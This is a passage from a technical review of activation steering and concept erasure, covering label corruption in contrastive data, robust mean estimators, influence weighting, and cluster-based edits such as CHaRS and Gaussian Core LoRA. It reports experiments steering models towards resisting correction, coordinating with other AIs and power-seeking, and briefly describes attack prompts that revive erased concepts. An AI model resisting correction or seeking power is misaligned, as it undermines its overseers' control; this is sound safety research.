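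The main score measures how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour, as the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). The steering strength α was chosen once for each model and behaviour, using the clean vector, and then kept fixed, so a vector that became shorter also had a weaker effect.

The experiments test how well a vector adds a behaviour, but a safety edit usually removes one. Subtracting a vector with the same errors may change a model's answers by a different amount than adding it would. For example, Anderson and colleagues steered the models towards resisting correction because the models already accepted it so readily that steering them further towards it had little effect.

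### Length and direction

Let δ be the clean difference in means and ε the share of corrupted pairs. With enough data, the estimate becomes

δ̂ = (1 − ε)δ for random text

δ̂ = (1 − 2ε)δ for swapped labels

δ̂ = (1 − ε)δ + εδ′ for examples of another behaviour

where δ′ is the other behaviour's difference in means. Random text only shortens the vector because it adds the same average to both classes, which cancels. At ε = 0.3, the vector keeps 70% of its length with random text and 40% with swapped labels.

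The measurements fit this account. Random text shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction, and steering scores changed little for most behaviours. Swapped labels shortened the vector much more, and scores for most behaviours fell substantially once more than 20% of the examples had swapped labels. Anderson and colleagues point out that anyone who can tune the steering strength after fitting would be almost unaffected. Tuning requires some correctly labelled test examples, but probably far fewer than fitting the vector does.

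Mixing in examples of another behaviour did the most harm, and the effect depended on the relationship between the two behaviours' clean vectors. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.67. When Anderson and colleagues mixed examples of behaviours opposed in this way, steering towards the intended behaviour weakened and the model showed more of the other one. If the two vectors are equally long, the formula gives a cosine between δ̂ and δ of 0.98 at ε = 0.2 but only 0.75 at ε = 0.4. This may help explain why steering tolerates moderate corruption and then gets worse quickly.

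The changes were smaller and less consistent for closely related behaviours, such as coordinating with other AIs and seeking power (cosine similarity of 0.80). The intended behaviour sometimes even became stronger, perhaps because the mixed examples captured a broader concept. But the vector still moved towards the other behaviour. In some experiments with Mistral and OLMo, the added examples weakened the intended behaviour without strengthening the other one.

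A developer who tests only the intended behaviour could easily miss such a side effect, and general benchmarks may not reveal it either. Steering with corrupted vectors barely changed scores on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 general-knowledge questions, although a test this small might not detect a loss of a few points.

The vectors for resisting correction and seeking power point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.57. This is also odd, because we might expect a model that seeks power to resist correction as well. The vectors may partly reflect how the question sets are worded, in which case even the clean ones don't represent the behaviours alone.

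### Where the Lee–Valiant estimator helps

Anderson and colleagues then replaced each class mean with the Lee–Valiant estimate, which gives less weight to examples far from a rough first estimate. With random text, it matched the clean result at up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, it came close to that result except at 40% corruption. It also undid most of the effect of mixing in an opposed behaviour and made almost no difference when the data were clean.

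For swapped labels, the improvement came from restoring the vector's length, since its direction stayed about the same. We can work out why this gets harder as the share of errors grows. In a class where a share ε of the examples belong to the other class, the mean moves a distance ε‖δ‖ towards that class. Apart from ordinary spread, correct examples are now ε‖δ‖ from the mean and wrong ones are (1 − ε)‖δ‖ from it. Their squared distances differ by

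(1 − ε)²‖δ‖² − ε²‖δ‖² = (1 − 2ε)‖δ‖²

This gap is 0.8‖δ‖² at ε = 0.1 but only 0.2‖δ‖² at ε = 0.4. Once it is small compared with the ordinary variation in squared distance, trimming removes correct and wrong examples at almost the same rate.

The estimator did worse with related behaviours. It usually reduced the unwanted behaviour, but it often also weakened the intended one slightly. When Anderson and colleagues added power-seeking examples to the wealth-seeking data, the estimator produced a vector more similar to the power-seeking one than the ordinary means did. They concluded that it had treated the genuine wealth-seeking examples as the outliers.

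This can happen if the genuine examples are more varied than the false ones. Suppose their total variances are T and T′, and their means are a distance D apart. The false examples lie further out on average only if

(1 − 2ε)D² > T − T′

With ε = 0.3, T = 50 and T′ = 45, trimming by distance would target the genuine examples whenever D is below about 3.5. Related behaviours are likely to have a small D, so distance from the centre is a poor guide to which examples are wrong.

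A developer would also have to guess how much to trim. In their earlier experiments, Anderson and Phillips gave the estimators the true share of corrupted examples, and the steering experiments used the same default settings. On clean Gaussian data, a simplified Lee–Valiant estimator became much less accurate when they set the expected share of corruption high.

### Why most robust estimators did little

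Anderson and colleagues also tried the median of means, quantum entropy scoring and coordinate-wise trimming. All did worse than Lee–Valiant, and most gave nearly the same result as the ordinary difference in means. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Estimating the two class means separately usually worked better than subtracting the two vectors in each pair and taking a robust mean of the differences.

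They suggest two reasons: the clean activations aren't Gaussian, and there are more dimensions than examples. To test the effect of sample size, they repeated some experiments with 8,068 training examples. The results varied less between runs, but corruption did about as much harm as before, and Lee–Valiant still corrected only part of it. They conclude that a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

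This result is expected for the ordinary difference in means, because more data does not average out contamination. The test is informative but not decisive for the filters. In 4,096 dimensions, Anderson and Phillips's threshold for suspicious variance falls from about 13 with 800 examples to 3.3 with 8,068, so a filter should detect much weaker contamination. But the theory behind filtering requires on the order of d/ε² examples, or about 100,000 at ε = 0.2.

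Anderson and Phillips's earlier experiments also suggest that the shape of the data matters. When they mixed embeddings of dog photographs into embeddings of cat photographs, only quantum entropy scoring and the median of means clearly beat the ordinary mean, even with many more examples than dimensions. On the embeddings of the word "field", the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator also worked well, with only 400 examples in up to 768 dimensions. An estimator can therefore work even when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

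Quantum entropy scoring may have found no outliers in the steering data simply because the raw activations were not rescaled. The method assumes a variance of 1, and if the unscaled activations vary much less than that, nothing will cross the threshold, whatever the shape of the data or the number of examples.

No estimator was best on every kind of embedding. A developer can compare estimators by swapping some labels in a small set of carefully checked examples and seeing which one comes closest to the clean vector.

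### From steering to erasure

The formulas for δ̂ show how corruption affects two ways of removing a concept. Subtracting δ̂ from the toxic class leaves a mean difference of δ − δ̂, while projecting out the direction of δ̂ leaves only the part of δ perpendicular to δ̂. The table shows how much of the original mean difference remains, assuming plenty of data and vectors of equal length for the two behaviours.

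| Corruption | Subtraction, ε = 0.2 | Projection, ε = 0.2 | Subtraction, ε = 0.4 | Projection, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Swapped labels | 40% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 37% | 22% | 73% | 67% |
| Related behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 13% | 12% | 25% | 25% |

A vector can therefore be good enough for steering but not for erasure. When 20% of the examples come from an opposed behaviour, δ̂ still has a cosine of 0.98 with δ, and steering with it should work well. But projecting out δ̂ leaves 22% of the mean difference. For the earlier pair of Gaussian classes with means 2 apart, the best classifier is right 59% of the time, a leakage of nine points above chance.

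Mixing in another behaviour can also make the edit remove too much. The projection deletes part of δ′ along with δ, so if δ′ comes from helpful answers included in the training data by mistake, the edit damages helpfulness.

The zeros for random text and swapped labels hold only when there is plenty of data. Corruption shrinks the signal but not the sampling noise, so the noise turns the vector further when the sample is small. In the earlier example with 400 examples per class, a total variance of 50 and means 2 apart, swapping 30% of the labels lowers the cosine from 0.97 to about 0.85. Projection then leaves 53% of the mean difference instead of 24%. Anderson and colleagues saw only small changes in direction with swapped labels, so 800 pairs were probably enough for their behaviours.

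### Label errors in real datasets

Error rates of 10–20% are plausible in real data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority of the models disagreed with the label for 25% of the sentences. In an earlier check, native English speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels they reviewed. Some of these sentences are probably borderline, so errors in real data may be less random than those in the steering experiments.

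An ordinary classifier can help find mislabeled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the model's activations and looked at sentences labeled grammatical that the classifier marked as ungrammatical. Most of the examples they list really are ungrammatical. Annotators' time is probably better spent checking disagreements like these than checking random examples.

Another approach is to clean the features instead of the examples. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to amplify the features whose averages differ most between the classes relative to their variance. They then computed the difference in means from the modified activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate of difference-in-means steering by 2 to 16 percentage points across six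 concepts. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so a 2-point gain is one additional success. The method also has two settings to tune, and tuning them on the test prompts would exaggerate the gain.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues added label errors on purpose. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels in 113 classification datasets and compared a classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features with logistic regression on the raw activations. On average, the features gave no meaningful advantage at any level of noise. This result gives little reason to expect the features to compensate for wrong labels, though they could still help with steering, which the experiment didn't test.

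### Faults shared by most examples

Robust estimators need most examples to be correct, so they can't correct a fault that affects the whole dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space. An edit fitted to last-token vectors from this dataset would partly capture punctuation, even if every label were correct.

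Truthfulness data can have a similar problem. Developers often fit steering vectors to TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* reports that a classifier can distinguish correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715 using only six surface features of the answers, including negation, hedging and length.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a problem that can arise when developers contrast a model's successes with its failures. The model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If it fails mostly on contradictions, its successes are mostly cases where the sentence follows. The difference in means between successes and failures then largely represents a preference for one answer rather than better reasoning. Using the first principal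 component instead of the difference in means did not avoid the problem.

The remedy is to change the data so that the unwanted difference cancels, for example by balancing the answers within each class or swapping the answer labels in half of the examples. If the same share of toxic and neutral texts end in a full stop, punctuation mostly drops out of the difference in means, and an ordinary mean is enough.

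### Weighting examples by influence

A correctly labelled example may still express a concept only weakly. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, give more weight to examples that express it strongly. To score a toxic comment, they estimate how training a little more on it would change the model's preference for toxic over harmless endings to a set of neutral prompts. The calculation discounts changes that would also disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text, for which they used 100 extracts from Wikipedia. They compute a separate score s for each layer, put it on a standard scale, and set the weight of each example in proportion to

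exp(s/τ)

where a small τ concentrates the weight on a few examples and a large one makes the weights nearly equal.

Dixon and colleagues added these weights to two existing methods, Act and LinEAS, which fit a separate affine map for each coordinate. Act calculates its maps directly, while LinEAS trains the maps in all layers together. The researchers fitted the edits on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. The table shows the share of the model's outputs that another language model judged toxic, the model's accuracy on MMLU (a general-knowledge exam with four options per question) and its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

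| Model and method | Toxic outputs | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 34.4% | 55.0% | 32.3 |
| Act | 8.3% | 52.4% | 32.4 |
| Act, weighted | 3.1% | 43.8% | 51.6 |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0% | 32.4 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 52.0% | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unedited | 26.8% | 56.2% | 24.2 |
| Act | 25.7% | 51.7% | 26.1 |
| Act, weighted | 17.7% | 27.6% | 34.7 |
| LinEAS | 10.1% | 55.4% | 25.5 |
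| LinEAS, weighted | 5.2% | 55.4% | 25.1 |

Weighting reduced toxicity in all four comparisons, but with Act it also lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the improvement could come from a stronger edit rather than a better direction. The most toxic comments probably lie further from neutral text than the average toxic comment, so giving them more weight makes the shift longer. The result for LinEAS on Llama is harder to explain by strength alone, because weighting halved toxicity without lowering MMLU accuracy or raising perplexity. Dixon and colleagues suggest that future comparisons hold perplexity or capability equal.

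The weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is 1/Σw² for weights w that add up to one. For 1,000 comments, it was between 10 and 100 in the middle layers. If it is 50, the sampling error of the mean is about 4.5 times as large as with equal weights. An edit that depends on so few comments may also miss kinds of toxicity that don't appear among them.

Dixon and colleagues did not test the method on deliberately corrupted data. The method would probably give little weight to random text or to neutral comments labelled as toxic, because training on them should not make toxic endings more likely. It could still give high scores to examples of a related behaviour, so it may also have difficulty with the case in which Lee–Valiant failed.

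Scoring comments by influence requires gradients and an estimate of the model's curvature, so Dixon and colleagues tried a score that takes less compute, the projection of each comment's activation onto a difference-in-means direction. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32 on Gemma. The scores therefore measure different things, but this doesn't show that influence is the better guide. Testing that would require fitting edits with each set of weights and comparing their leakage and damage.

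## Mixture models and edits that depend on the input

Suppose the embeddings of harmless text are at the origin, 80% of harmful text is at (4, 0), and the other 20% is at (0, 4). The harmful mean is (3.2, 0.8). Subtracting this mean from every harmful vector moves the large cluster to (0.8, −0.8), which is 1.1 from the origin, but moves the small one to (−3.2, 3.2), increasing its distance from the origin from 4 to 4.5. Subtracting each cluster's own mean, (4, 0) for the large one and (0, 4) for the small one, would move both to the origin.

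An edit based on a mixture model represents the concept as several clusters and uses a routing rule to decide which cluster's shift to apply to each input. The routing rule matters at least as much as the clusters.

### What a single shift misses

If two clusters need shifts that differ by a distance D, the mean shift misses each cluster by D times the other cluster's share. In the example D is 5.7, so the large cluster is off by 0.2 × 5.7 = 1.1 and the small one by 0.8 × 5.7 = 4.5. With shares p and 1 − p, the average squared miss is

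p(1 − p)D²

which is 5.12 here. The small cluster holds a fifth of the vectors and accounts for four fifths of the miss.

Varying the strength of the edit helps with over-removal but doesn't solve this problem. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts how strongly an edit acts on each input. At any given level of toxicity, this gave higher accuracy on MMLU and lower perplexity than steering every input equally. But moving the small cluster along the direction of the mean difference can't bring it closer to the origin than 3.9, whatever the strength.

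### Linear-AcT

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, improve on the plain shift in a different way. Their edit, Linear-AcT, handles each coordinate separately. It sorts the toxic values a and the neutral values b of a coordinate, pairs them in order, and fits a line by least squares:

b ≈ ωa + β

In one dimension, pairing sorted values gives the optimal transport map for distributions of any shape, so the line approximates that map. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps layer by layer, in order, to activations that the earlier maps have already changed.

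When removing a concept, Linear-AcT changes a value only if it lies within the range of the toxic values used for fitting. For n examples from a continuous distribution, a new value from the same distribution falls outside this range with probability 2/(n + 1), however heavy the tails are. With 400 examples, the edit would skip about 20 of 4,096 coordinates in a typical vector. It may skip more in practice, because Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps to averages over the tokens of a text, and single tokens vary more than averages. The rule protects extreme vectors from a badly estimated map, but it leaves part of the concept in them.

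"Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations" describes activations as mostly having a single peak and leaves multimodal distributions aside. In its toxicity tests, even adjusting the spread brought little benefit. On Gemma 2 2B, matching only the means cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.54%, while Linear-AcT, which also adjusts the spread, cut it to 0.56%. On Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 1.38% with the means alone and to 1.35% with Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT raised Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.81, compared with 0.23 for matching only the means.

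### CHaRS, step by step

Abdullaev and colleagues call their method CHaRS, after the title of their paper. They begin by modelling each class as a Gaussian mixture. Let p(k | h) be the probability that the vector h came from toxic cluster k, let pₖ be that cluster's share of the toxic class, and let γₖₗ be the share of the class that goes from toxic cluster k to neutral cluster l. The ideal edit is then

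T(h) = Σₖₗ p(k | h) (γₖₗ / pₖ) Tₖₗ(h)

where Tₖₗ is the Gaussian transport map between the two clusters. Because a few hundred examples can't support a full covariance for every cluster, they assume that paired clusters have equal covariances, which turns each Tₖₗ into a shift. CHaRS then has four steps:

1. Cluster. Run k-means on the toxic vectors and, separately, on the neutral ones. This gives toxic centroids aᵢ, neutral centroids bⱼ and each cluster's share of its class.
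2. Match. Choose a table P, where Pᵢⱼ is the share of toxic vectors to send from cluster i to neutral cluster j. The rows must add up to the toxic shares and the columns to the neutral shares.
3. Route. For a new vector h, compute k(h, aᵢ) = exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²), which is larger for nearer centroids.
4. Shift. Average all the shifts bⱼ − aᵢ, with weights proportional to Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ), multiply by the strength α and add the result to h.

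The table in step 2 minimises

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The first sum favours pairing nearby clusters. The second favours spreading each cluster over several targets, and its influence grows with λ. This problem is called entropic optimal transport, and a standard algorithm solves it by starting from the matrix with entries exp(−‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖²/λ) and rescaling the rows and columns in turn until they have the required totals.

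In the 80/20 example, a vector at (0, 4) should move straight down to the origin. With σ = 2, its own cluster's shift gets 93% of the weight, and the vector ends up 0.4 from the origin. With σ = 4, that weight falls to 40%, and the vector ends up 3.4 away. The small cluster starts with a lower weight because the weights include the cluster shares, and the large cluster's share is four times as big.

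*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) had already combined clustered steering vectors with a probe for each cluster. It computes those vectors from truthful and untruthful answers to the same question, whereas CHaRS doesn't need such pairs.

### Toxicity results

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Both methods edited the layers in sequence. The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier and a language model judged toxic, perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU accuracy.

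| Model and edit | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, model judge | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
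| Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT on all three models, though on Gemma the classifier's figures differ by only about one continuation in 700. CHaRS also had higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than Linear-AcT on every model, although Abdullaev and colleagues say it does not reduce general ability. On Llama, CHaRS raised perplexity by 0.68 and Linear-AcT by 0.15. CHaRS may therefore simply be a stronger edit, and comparing the two at equal perplexity would help to settle this.

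The results also don't isolate the effect of the clusters. With one cluster per class, CHaRS is the difference-in-means shift, so the natural baseline is that shift applied at every layer.

With K clusters per class, the shifts in CHaRS differ from their average only within a subspace of at most 2K − 2 dimensions. A variant of CHaRS keeps only the main directions of this subspace, and dropping the rest changed toxicity very little.

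Abdullaev and colleagues tested how the number of clusters affected the edit for refusal, not toxicity. They found no clear trend between one and 15 clusters, although several settings did better than a single cluster. Giving each cluster its own diagonal covariance made the edit less effective with both one and five clusters. They suggest this was because they had too little data. Splitting their 416 harmful prompts into five clusters left an average of about 83 examples per cluster from which to estimate several thousand variances.

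### Why CHaRS can behave like a single vector

*One Vector or Many?* proves that the matching in step 2 has no effect on the average shift. Let pᵢ be the share of toxic cluster i and Dᵢ its shift, the average of bⱼ − aᵢ over the neutral clusters it goes to. Then

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = μ₀ − μ₁

for every table P with the right row and column totals. The columns add up to the neutral shares, so the targets average to the neutral mean, and the starting points average to the toxic mean. In the 80/20 example, 0.8 × (−4, 0) + 0.2 × (0, −4) = (−3.2, −0.8), which is the mean difference again.

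CHaRS therefore makes a different edit from the single vector only when an input's routing weights differ from the cluster shares. If the kernel is nearly flat, every input gets the mean difference, even if the clusters fit the data well.

High dimensions tend to make the kernel flat. Suppose each harmful cluster has a total variance of 50 around its centroid. A vector from the small cluster then has a squared distance of about 50 from its own centroid and 82 from the other. CHaRS sets the kernel width from the median squared distance. If σ² is 66, midway between the two, the kernel is only 1.27 times as large for the vector's own centroid as for the other. After we multiply by the cluster shares, the small cluster gets 24% of the weight, and the shift is (−3.0, −1.0), close to the mean difference.

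Yet this vector is easy to classify. If the variance along the line between the centroids is 1, choosing the nearest centroid gives the correct cluster 99.8% of the time. The ideal formula would use that variance and give nearly all the weight to the correct cluster. Abdullaev and colleagues chose the wide kernel to avoid overconfident routing, but it discards most of the information about which cluster the vector belongs to.

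The results in *One Vector or Many?* are consistent with this account. The paper compared the CHaRS code with adding the mean difference, both at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B. The two edits were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, which covered toxicity and perplexity at two strengths, within margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The experiments did not include Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where CHaRS had improved most on Linear-AcT, and they used different toxicity classifiers and a different way of generating text.

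A more selective version did beat the single vector. It used 32 clusters of individual tokens rather than of text averages, with a small λ and a narrow kernel, and edited one layer. At α = 3, the single vector (the mean difference) removed 76–85% of the toxicity. The selective version left 37–39% less toxicity than the single vector did on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. Its perplexity was somewhat higher than the single vector's at equal strength, but slightly lower when the single vector was made strong enough to reach the same toxicity. The gain also appeared with two other classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma.

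However, some of the gain may come from a better single direction rather than from treating inputs differently, because a nearly constant shift computed from the same 32 clusters also left 14–30% less toxicity than the mean difference. A strength of α = 3 also goes well beyond optimal transport (α = 1), so the edit pushes toxic vectors far past the neutral ones instead of placing them there.

The selective version moved function words and punctuation less than the mean difference did, and moved words common in toxic comments at least as much. That should limit over-removal. But when λ was as large as in the CHaRS code and everything else stayed the same, the edit destroyed the text at α = 3.

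### Choosing one cluster instead of blending

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) avoids the flat kernel by giving each input a single direction. It edits only the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) where a linear probe predicts the concept best. In each of these heads, it forms two to six clusters per class and matches them one to one across classes. One version of the edit uses the direction of the cluster nearest the input, and the other uses the direction that deviates least from the input's activation.

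Their matching rule makes the directions as parallel as possible, whereas CHaRS favours short shifts. Parallel directions are a cautious choice if the concept changes the vectors in the same way in every cluster and the clusters differ only in topic. If the clusters need different shifts, as in the 80/20 example, the matching rule makes the edit more like a single-vector edit.

For larger numbers of clusters, Wang and colleagues suggest a faster rule that compares each direction with the overall mean difference. They state that the plain average of the matched directions equals this difference whenever both classes have the same number of clusters, but this also requires suitable cluster sizes. In the 80/20 example, the plain average of the two shifts is (−2, −2), while the overall mean difference is (−3.2, −0.8).

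On TruthfulQA, they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by refusing to answer. Their edit improved this measure by an average of 9.9% over the best single-direction method.

### Gaussian Core LoRA

CHaRS can also move harmless inputs, because its weights add up to one for every input. For example, a harmless vector at the origin, equally far from both harmful clusters, moves by the whole mean difference. Methods for image generators deal with this problem by first checking whether a prompt is close to the target concept. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares each prompt with several examples of a concept, called prototypes, and steers the image away from the most similar one. If no similarity exceeds a threshold, it leaves the prompt alone.

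*Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines such a check with a Gaussian mixture. The method edits diffusion models, which produce an image by repeatedly predicting and removing noise, guided by a text prompt. It builds on LoRA, a common way to adapt a model by adding the product BA of two small trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix W. The product has low rank because B has only a few columns and A only a few rows.

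For each broad concept, such as violence, Gong and colleagues generated 1,000 unsafe prompts. They averaged each prompt's token vectors from the model's text encoder and kept enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance. They then fitted a mixture with diagonal covariances and chose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. This gave three components for hate and harassment, five for violence, and four for each of the other concepts. Because they built the prompts by filling templates, the components may partly reflect the templates.

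The mixture controls the edit in two ways. First, it provides a gate. For a prompt with features z, let r be the squared distance to the nearest component, scaled by the component's covariance and divided by a cutoff. The cutoff covers 90% or 95% of the component's training prompts. The gate is

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − r)/0.2))

The gate's value is 0.99 at the centre of a component, 0.5 at the cutoff and 0.08 at r = 1.5. The gate protects distant prompts, but it also weakens the edit for the most unusual unsafe prompts.

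Second, the mixture adapts the edit to the kind of prompt. A small network receives the probabilities that the prompt belongs to each component and produces a matrix C, which goes between the two LoRA factors:

ΔW = g B C A, with C = I + 0.5R

The Frobenius norm of R (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 1, and all prompts share A and B. At the rank of 8 that Gong and colleagues used for unsafe concepts, the norm of I is 2.8, so the part of C that depends on the prompt is at most 18% as large as the fixed part. The edit is therefore mostly an ordinary LoRA with a limited adjustment for each component.

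A language model rewrites each unsafe prompt into a safe one that keeps the rest of the scene. Training then uses two losses. The first mainly addresses under-removal by making the edited model's noise prediction for the unsafe prompt match the original model's prediction for the safe one. The second, with half the weight, mainly addresses over-removal by keeping the edited model's predictions for safe prompts unchanged.

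Gong and colleagues generated 400 images for each concept with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the table shows the share that a classifier flagged as unsafe. MACE merges separate LoRA adapters, and Prototype is the method with the similarity threshold. The last two rows are for ordinary prompts. FID compares the distribution of generated images with a reference set (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts (higher is better).

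| Measure | Unedited | MACE | Prototype | Gaussian Core LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Harassment | 19.3% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Illegal activity | 19.8% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Self-harm | 35.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Sexual | 55.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Shocking | 41.8% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Violence | 39.5% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| FID | – | 38.5 | 26.5 | 22.6 |
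| CLIP score | 28.6 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 27.4 |

Gong and colleagues report that their method lowers the average share of unsafe images by 7.95% relative to the best rival. The averages are 4.6% for their method and 5.0% for the rival, a difference of about 11 images out of 2,800, which could easily be chance. The improvement in preservation is clearer, since both measures favour their method by a good margin. However, FID registers only differences in means and covariances, because it is the Gaussian transport cost between two sets of image features.

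Attackers can search for prompts that bring an erased concept back. Against three such attacks, each tuned separately to every edited model, Gaussian Core LoRA produced unsafe images in 2.0%, 14.5% and 10.0% of cases. Its rates were the lowest of the methods compared on the first two attacks. On the third, the prototype method did slightly better, at 9.3%.

The best evidence for the mixture comes from removing parts of the method. An ordinary LoRA left 15.3% unsafe images for violence and 4.8% for sexual content. Assigning each prompt to a single component reduced these to 9.5% and 2.3%, and the full method, which uses the probabilities, reduced them to 5.5% and zero. The drop in percentage points was larger for violence, which has more components. But Gong and colleagues report no preservation scores for this comparison, and they omit a version with the gate and a fixed C. The gate alone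 might explain part of the gain by letting the adapter act strongly on unsafe prompts without affecting other prompts.

They also checked whether the components need different edits, which matters more than whether the clusters are real. For each prompt, they computed the gradient of the first loss, which gives the direction in which training would change the weights. For violence, the average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.21 within a component and 0.06 between components. For sexual content, it was 0.24 and 0.12. The components therefore capture something relevant to the edit, although most of the variation between prompts is within components.

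The number of components affected the balance between the two failures. For violence, three components left 7.8% of images unsafe with an FID of 21.8, five left 5.5% with 23.2, and seven left 5.8% with 25.1. Going from five to seven did more damage without removing more unsafe content. In a test that erased 50 celebrities with one adapter, the criterion chose only 30 components, so a component need not correspond to anything a person would name.

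### A Gaussian over concept vectors

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, also replace a single vector with a distribution, but theirs describes possible concept vectors rather than the data. For each concept, they generated 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a logistic regression on the model's representations and kept its weight vector. They repeated the sampling and training 1,000 times, then fitted a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance to the weight vectors, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace.

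The spread of this Gaussian mainly reflects how much a probe changes with its training sample. Two of the original weight vectors typically had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, while vectors drawn from near the centre of the Gaussian had similarities above 0.93. The spread helps us judge how reliable a direction is, but it doesn't reveal clusters. In the 80/20 example, nearly every sample of 1,000 harmful texts contains between 17% and 23% from the small cluster. If we computed a difference in means from each sample, its direction would typically vary by about one degree, so all the vectors would be close to the same compromise between the two clusters and none would point to the small one.

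Zhao and colleagues tested the vectors by steering Llama 2 7B Chat towards joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones. They drew vectors within one to five standard deviations of the centre and steered with the average of each set. The best joyfulness scores were 2.98 for one standard deviation and between 2.46 and 2.72 for the others. A single probe trained on all the data reached 3.02, and the difference in means reached 1.80.

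They conclude that vectors near the centre work best. But a Gaussian is symmetric, so the average of many draws is close to its centre whatever the range. If each average covers about 1,000 draws, as in their other tests, the five steering vectors have cosine similarities of about 0.999 with one another, and the differences in their scores are mostly evaluation noise. The distribution seems to offer little over a single well-trained probe for steering, and the experiment did not test removing a harmful concept.

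### When extra clusters are worth their cost

Storage and speed are minor concerns. For Gemma 2 2B, storing 32 clusters per class takes about 147,000 numbers per layer, compared with 2,304 for a single vector. On harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B processed 5,487 tokens per second with CHaRS and 5,493 with a single vector.

The shortage of examples is a greater cost. If n harmful vectors have a total variance T around their cluster centres, the sampling error of a single mean adds about T/n to the average squared miss. With K clusters, each centroid depends on fewer examples, and the errors add KT/n. Ignoring routing errors, a second cluster therefore reduces the average miss only if

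p(1 − p)D² > T/n

With T = 50 and n = 400, the right side is 0.125. The left side is 5.12 in the 80/20 example, so two shifts are much better than one. But for a cluster with 2% of the vectors, whose shift differs from the main one by a distance of 2, the left side is only 0.08, so the cluster's eight examples are not enough to estimate a separate shift.

Misrouting can cause larger errors than sampling does. If a vector from the small cluster gets the large cluster's shift, it moves from (0, 4) to (−4, 4). That is 5.7 from the origin, farther than the single shift would leave it. If a share m of all inputs go to the wrong cluster, the average squared miss is mD², where D is the distance between the cluster means. In the example, two shifts do better than one only if m is below about 16%. For the large cluster alone, the limit is 4%, because the single shift already suits it fairly well.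 A developer who adds clusters to help a rare group can therefore make the edit worse for the common one.

The fitted clusters can also depend on the random start of k-means. When *One Vector or Many?* left the cluster shares out of the routing weights, changing only that start moved the average shift as much as compressing the model's weights to four bits did. With the shares included, the average shift was more stable and stayed much closer to the mean difference. Including the shares therefore protects the edit from badly estimated small clusters, but it also gives genuine small clusters less weight.

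## Telling a rare cluster from outliers

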